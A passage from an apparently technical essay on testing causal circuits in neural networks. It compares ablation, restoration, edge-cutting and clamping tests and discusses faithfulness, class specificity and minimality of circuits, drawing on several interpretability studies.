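| Anger | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.68–0.91 |
| Disgust | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.75 |
| Fear | 1.45 | 1.73 | 1.26 | 0.91 | 0.73–1.05 |
| Joy | 1.29 | 1.54 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Sadness | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.59–0.87 |

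When Shu and colleagues ablated the upstream group, the downstream activation also fell for every emotion in every model. They conclude that the groups form a sequential pathway. The results do rule out an AND gate between unconnected groups, because with one, the downstream activation would not have fallen and restoring it would have recovered nothing.

Restoring the later features after an upstream ablation gives weaker evidence that those features are a further step in the computation. The SAEs take the residual stream as input, and most of what is in it at one layer is still there at the next. The next layer's SAE therefore probably has features for nearly the same directions, and restoring them puts back much of what the upstream ablation removed. Much of the score would then recover even if the network did no further computation on that information between the two layers. Using features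 from the outputs of attention layers and MLPs, or from layers further apart, would give a stricter test.

The restoration test also lacks a control that restores other features. Features for a different emotion would be a better control than random features, provided the upstream ablation changed them. The ablation leaves most random features unchanged, and restoring an unchanged feature does nothing. Anger would be a good choice for disgust, since the activity of the two feature groups has an average correlation of 0.48 across texts. If restoring the anger features recovered the disgust logit almost as well, the path would not be specific to disgust.

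Shu and colleagues report no joint ablation, so we can't calculate the overlap. If the two groups didn't interact, the joint drop for fear would be 1.45 + 1.73 − 1.26 = 1.92, and any difference from this figure would measure their interaction. The recovered shares also call for some caution because they seem to be averages of separate ratios. For fear, dividing the average restored logit by the average upstream drop gives 0.87 instead of 0.91.

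### Cutting only the connection

The opposite intervention leaves the upstream node intact and sets the downstream node to *d*′, its value in the run that ablated only the upstream node. The rest of the network still receives the upstream node's intact value, so any drop in the score must come from the change in the downstream node. The drop is *y*(*u*₁, *d*₁) − *y*(*u*₁, *d*′), which equals the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction.

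Marks and colleagues define the effect of an edge between neighbouring nodes in this way, but they estimate it instead of cutting the edge. They multiply three numbers: how fast the score changes with the downstream node, how fast the downstream node changes with the upstream node, and how much the ablation changes the upstream node. When two nodes are also connected through intermediate ones, they subtract the indirect effect so that each edge's estimate includes only the direct effect.

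The estimate saves much computation when a graph has thousands of features, but it can miss an edge if the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is *y* = min(*d*, 4) and the upstream ablation lowers *d* from 5 to 2. Small changes around *d* = 5 don't affect the score, so the estimated effect is zero, but lowering *d* to 2 lowers *y* from 4 to 2. Marks and colleagues found a related error for single nodes, where the simplest estimate was too small in the earliest parts of the network. They reduced it by averaging the slope over ten points between the intact and replacement values.

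For a single pair of features, the researcher can measure the effect directly instead of estimating it, by recording *d*′ in the run that ablates only the upstream feature and inserting it into the intact run. This covers every route from the upstream node to the downstream one, including those through intermediate nodes, as the claim of a shared path requires. Cutting only the direct edge could fail to block the influence of a wheel feature that reaches the car feature through several layers.

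### Why the tests can give different shares

Restoring and cutting both measure how much the change from *d*₁ to *d*′ affects the score, but restoring is done with the upstream node ablated and cutting with it intact. Clamping, which the three-ablation experiment uses, measures how much of the upstream effect disappears when the downstream node is ablated. All three give the same share of the upstream effect if the nodes' contributions add, but the shares may differ if the nodes interact.

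| Network | Restoring | Cutting | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain with bypass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of unconnected nodes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Downstream node falls, but stays high enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product of connected nodes (*d* = *u*, *y* = *u* × *d*) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bypass with product | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Chain with backup | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the product of connected nodes, restoring *d* recovers none of the score because the score also requires *u* itself. A researcher who ran only this test would wrongly reject the path. In the chain with a backup, clamping *d* at zero activates the backup, so the three ablations don't reveal the path. Restoring *d* doesn't activate the backup, so it reverses the whole drop in the score.

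Both extra tests are therefore worth running. If neither restoring nor cutting changes the score on any image, none of the upstream effect passes through that activation, at least for the replacement value used. If the two shares differ a lot, the nodes interact, and the researcher should report both shares instead of a single percentage.

### Causes that ablation misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two general problems with learning a network's causal structure from interventions of this kind. One is that ablating a cause has no effect if another cause is enough to produce the same outcome. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one throw at a time suggests that neither rock broke the bottle.

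This is the same OR gate as before. Mueller compares backup heads to a variant of the rock-throwing example in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, so Billy's has nothing to break. A researcher would have to remove Suzy's throw to discover Billy's role.

Researchers usually choose features for the three-ablation experiment that each lower the score a lot when ablated alone. This excludes any pair in which either feature can fully replace the other. If superadditive results are rare among the chosen pairs, the selection method may be the only reason.

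It is unclear how common the simultaneous kind is. Mueller notes that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, each usually adds something measurable. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues describe in GPT-2 come close to an example, since removing either connection alone had almost no effect.

Mueller offers several ways to reduce the problem:

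- **Ablate what is already known, then search again.** Conditional co-ablation does this for backups, but it needs a known component to start from.
- **Search over sets of components.** Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, so a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, is a compromise.
- **Activate components as well as removing them.** If neither rock would otherwise be in the air, throwing one is enough to show that it can break the bottle.
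- **Use more varied inputs.** A feature for geography and one for politics might each be enough to make a model predict a country's name. They look redundant on texts about both subjects but not on texts about only one.

Tang and colleagues use two searches to find the earlier heads that supply information to a later head. The first ablates all the earlier heads except one and checks whether the later head still works. The second ablates the earlier heads one at a time. If several heads supply copies of the same information, only the first search finds them, because ablating one leaves the other copies in place. If the later head depends on two different pieces of information from different heads, no single head is enough to keep it working, but ablating either one causes a drop in its performance.

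Their small transformer contained both cases. The keep-one test identified the heads that supply the output head with a symbol's position in the question. It failed for the part of the circuit that computes a symbol's position within a function's definition. Removing heads one at a time showed that this part depends mainly on two heads, one supplying the symbol's position and the other the position of the function's name. Tang and colleagues suggest that a later head subtracts one position from the other. If they are right, this is an AND gate whose two inputs have different roles, the pattern Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2.

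### Effects that don't carry along a chain

The other problem is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A having any overall effect on C. In Mueller's example, also from the philosophical literature, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would have survived without the boulder too.

We can write this as a small network. Let *u* be 1 if the boulder rolls, let *d* = *u* be 1 if the hiker ducks, and let *y* = 1 − *u*(1 − *d*) be 1 if the hiker survives. Then *y* drops by 0 when we remove the boulder, by 1 when we prevent the hiker from ducking, and by 0 when we do both. The overlap is therefore 1 even though the upstream drop is zero, and no share can be calculated.

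Restoring also fails to reveal the path, because making the hiker duck when there is no boulder doesn't change the outcome. Cutting the connection, so that the boulder rolls but the hiker fails to duck, lowers the score by 1. A network could have the same structure if a wheel feature raised the "car" score through a car feature and lowered it equally through a bicycle feature. The wheel feature's total effect would be zero, and a researcher who screened features by ablating each one alone would discard it.

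Mueller cites conditions which guarantee that if one node affects a second and the second affects a third, then the first affects the third. The middle node must lie on every path from the first node to the last, and the first node must be able to set the middle node to any of its possible values. Single features will rarely meet these conditions, because a network has many other paths. A whole layer meets the first condition, but it is too large to interpret.

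Mueller argues that these puzzles about yes-or-no causes also apply to neural networks, where effects come in degrees, because a strong effect of A on B and a strong effect of B on C can still combine into a weak effect of A on C. Researchers also usually convert the degrees to a yes or no by applying a threshold to decide which nodes belong in a circuit.

Each edge is best treated as a claim about the two nodes it connects, and longer chains need separate tests. Mueller also recommends keeping some nodes that affect later features but have no measurable effect on the output. For example, Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. It contained a layer 3 feature for counting upward that had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show where the feature came from.

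Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target score. The new graph included features for particular numbers, which feed features for lists of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences. It also included features for citations written as numbers in brackets, which probably matter only because the texts contained many such citations. Keeping every such influence would make a graph unreadable, so Mueller suggests using more varied texts and testing the graph on separate data.

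### Is the circuit enough on its own?

Even a well-tested path between two necessary features may be only a small part of how the network computes the score. To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it. Marks and colleagues measure the result as

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m*(*C*) is the average target score with only the circuit intact, *m*(*M*) is the whole model's score, and *m*(∅) is the score with everything ablated. The ideal value is 1. To check that the circuit is complete, they apply the same formula to everything outside it, where the ideal value is 0.

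On verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated this performance. But the results depended on the SAE error terms, and removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The small circuit that the researchers interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so their interpretation covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

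A wheel feature and a car feature would almost certainly fail this test by themselves, because two features can be part of a circuit for "car" but are unlikely to be the whole circuit.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also rank features differently. Shu and colleagues measured how often ablating an emotion's features changed a correct prediction, and how often inserting those features' activations into texts about other emotions changed the prediction to that emotion. Joy had the second-highest rate of the six emotions under ablation and the second-lowest under insertion. Inserting the activations for disgust often produced a prediction of "anger" instead.

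Tang and colleagues tested a more demanding prediction about their circuit, that swapping the position information of two symbols at an early head would make the output head attend to the wrong colour of the two. Its attention shifted as predicted, but not when they shuffled the positions at random. The model's accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 percent, because other heads also contribute to the output. A specific, predicted wrong answer is much harder to attribute to general damage than a drop in the score.

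### A test on a semantic task

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested for both sufficiency and necessity. Their sentences have the form "The bridge was inspected by the", where a person should follow, or "The bridge was flooded by the", where a thing should. The target score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of nouns for things.

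They ranked the edges of four language models by estimated importance. Then, in the run on the "thing" sentence, they replaced the signals on the highest-ranked edges with those from the run on the "person" sentence, and measured how much of the difference in score this restored. Their formula is the same as for restoring a downstream node, except that the two runs differ in their whole input rather than in one ablated node. The smallest circuits that restored at least 85 percent of the difference contained 1.74 percent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B, and 7 to 13 percent in the other three models.

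Control sets of random edges, equal in size to the circuit, restored 86 to 94 percentage points less of the difference than the circuit did, and ablating them did much less damage. Repeating the search on three different samples of sentences gave nearly the same circuits, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Punzo and colleagues describe the circuits as both sufficient and necessary for the task, but the circuits transferred only partly to related tasks.

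The circuits also describe only the cases in which the models succeed. To succeed, a model had to favor people in one sentence of a pair and things in the other, which would happen by chance in 25 percent of pairs. The models succeeded on 45 to 50 percent, and the researchers discarded the rest. They also discarded pairs with a small difference in score. This was sensible, because the restored share is calculated by dividing by that difference, but it limits the conclusion to clear cases.

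### Is the circuit specific to the class?

A node can be necessary for "car" because the network needs it for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples.

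One study measured necessity by subtracting the accuracy after ablating the circuit from the accuracy after ablating a random set of components of the same size, then dividing by the intact accuracy. With the main method for estimating importance, necessity averaged 0.56, and it was 0.49 in Llama-3.2-3B. On average, then, ablating a circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating the same number of random components did, and the difference was more than half of the intact accuracy.

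But ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits:

| Unit | Typical share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

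The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent between examples but not specific, because different tasks mostly used the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The circuits of neurons were specific but varied greatly between examples. A second method for estimating importance gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. However, it selected quite different components, and its head-and-MLP circuits had an average necessity of only 0.11.

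These findings for heads and MLPs changed little when mean ablation replaced zero ablation. Average necessity rose from 0.56 to 0.59, the specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points, and the individual drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. A floor effect may explain some of the missing specificity, because two ablations that both destroy accuracy look equally harmful.

The result for SAE features is the most relevant to the three-ablation experiment, although it comes from only one model, Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of features were about as specific as circuits of neurons. The gap was 28.3 percent of the intact accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. The feature circuits were only slightly more consistent between examples. If this holds for image classifiers, a wheel feature and a car feature may be specific to cars but matter in only some photographs of them. Researchers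 should therefore report how many images show the overlap as well as its average size.

Testing specificity takes little extra work, because each of the four runs already gives the logits for all classes. The researcher can calculate the drops and the overlap for "truck" and "boat" from the same runs, and then repeat the runs on photographs of trucks and boats. If the overlap is just as large for every class, the features may lie on one path, but the network uses that path generally.

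### Is every part of the circuit needed?

A circuit is minimal if removing any of its parts makes it noticeably worse while everything outside it is ablated. Testing for this reveals nodes that a search included by mistake, but more than one circuit can pass. If the score is max(*a*, *b*), then *a* alone and *b* alone are each minimal sufficient circuits, though neither describes the whole mechanism.

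Tang and colleagues reduced the circuit in their transformer until every remaining head had a different role. The circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour by itself, but its individual heads are not necessary. Removing any single head from the intact model hardly affects performance, because other heads do similar work.

Adding nodes to a circuit can also make its predictions worse. Suppose three nodes contribute 3, −4 and 2 to a score, and the network predicts "car" if the total is above zero. The first node alone gives a score of 3, which matches the network's prediction. Adding the second lowers the score to −1, which does not match, and adding the third raises it to 1, which matches again. The negative name movers in GPT-2 oppose the correct answer in the same way as the second node. A circuit that omits such components can match the network's predictions but misrepresent how the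 network reaches them, so researchers should test several sizes of circuit instead of stopping at the first that works.

### Which test supports which claim

Each claim in the table needs its own test. The last column gives the result that would refute the claim for the images and replacement values used.

| Claim | Required test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The upstream node matters for the score | Ablate it and matched random nodes | Its drop is no larger than theirs |
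| It influences the downstream node | Record the downstream activation while ablating it | The activation is the same on every image |
| Part of its effect passes through the downstream node | Restore the downstream node, and separately cut the connection | Neither changes the score on any image |
| All of its effect passes through the downstream node | Clamp the downstream node at several values, with the upstream node intact and ablated | Ablating the upstream node still changes the score |
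| The two nodes can fully replace each other | Ablate each alone, then both | Either single ablation causes a clear drop, or the joint one doesn't |
| The proposed circuit is sufficient | Ablate everything outside it | The score falls far below the intact score |
| The circuit is specific to the class | Measure the same ablations on other classes | Other classes lose as much |
| The circuit is minimal | Remove each part while everything outside the circuit is ablated | Removing some part makes no difference |
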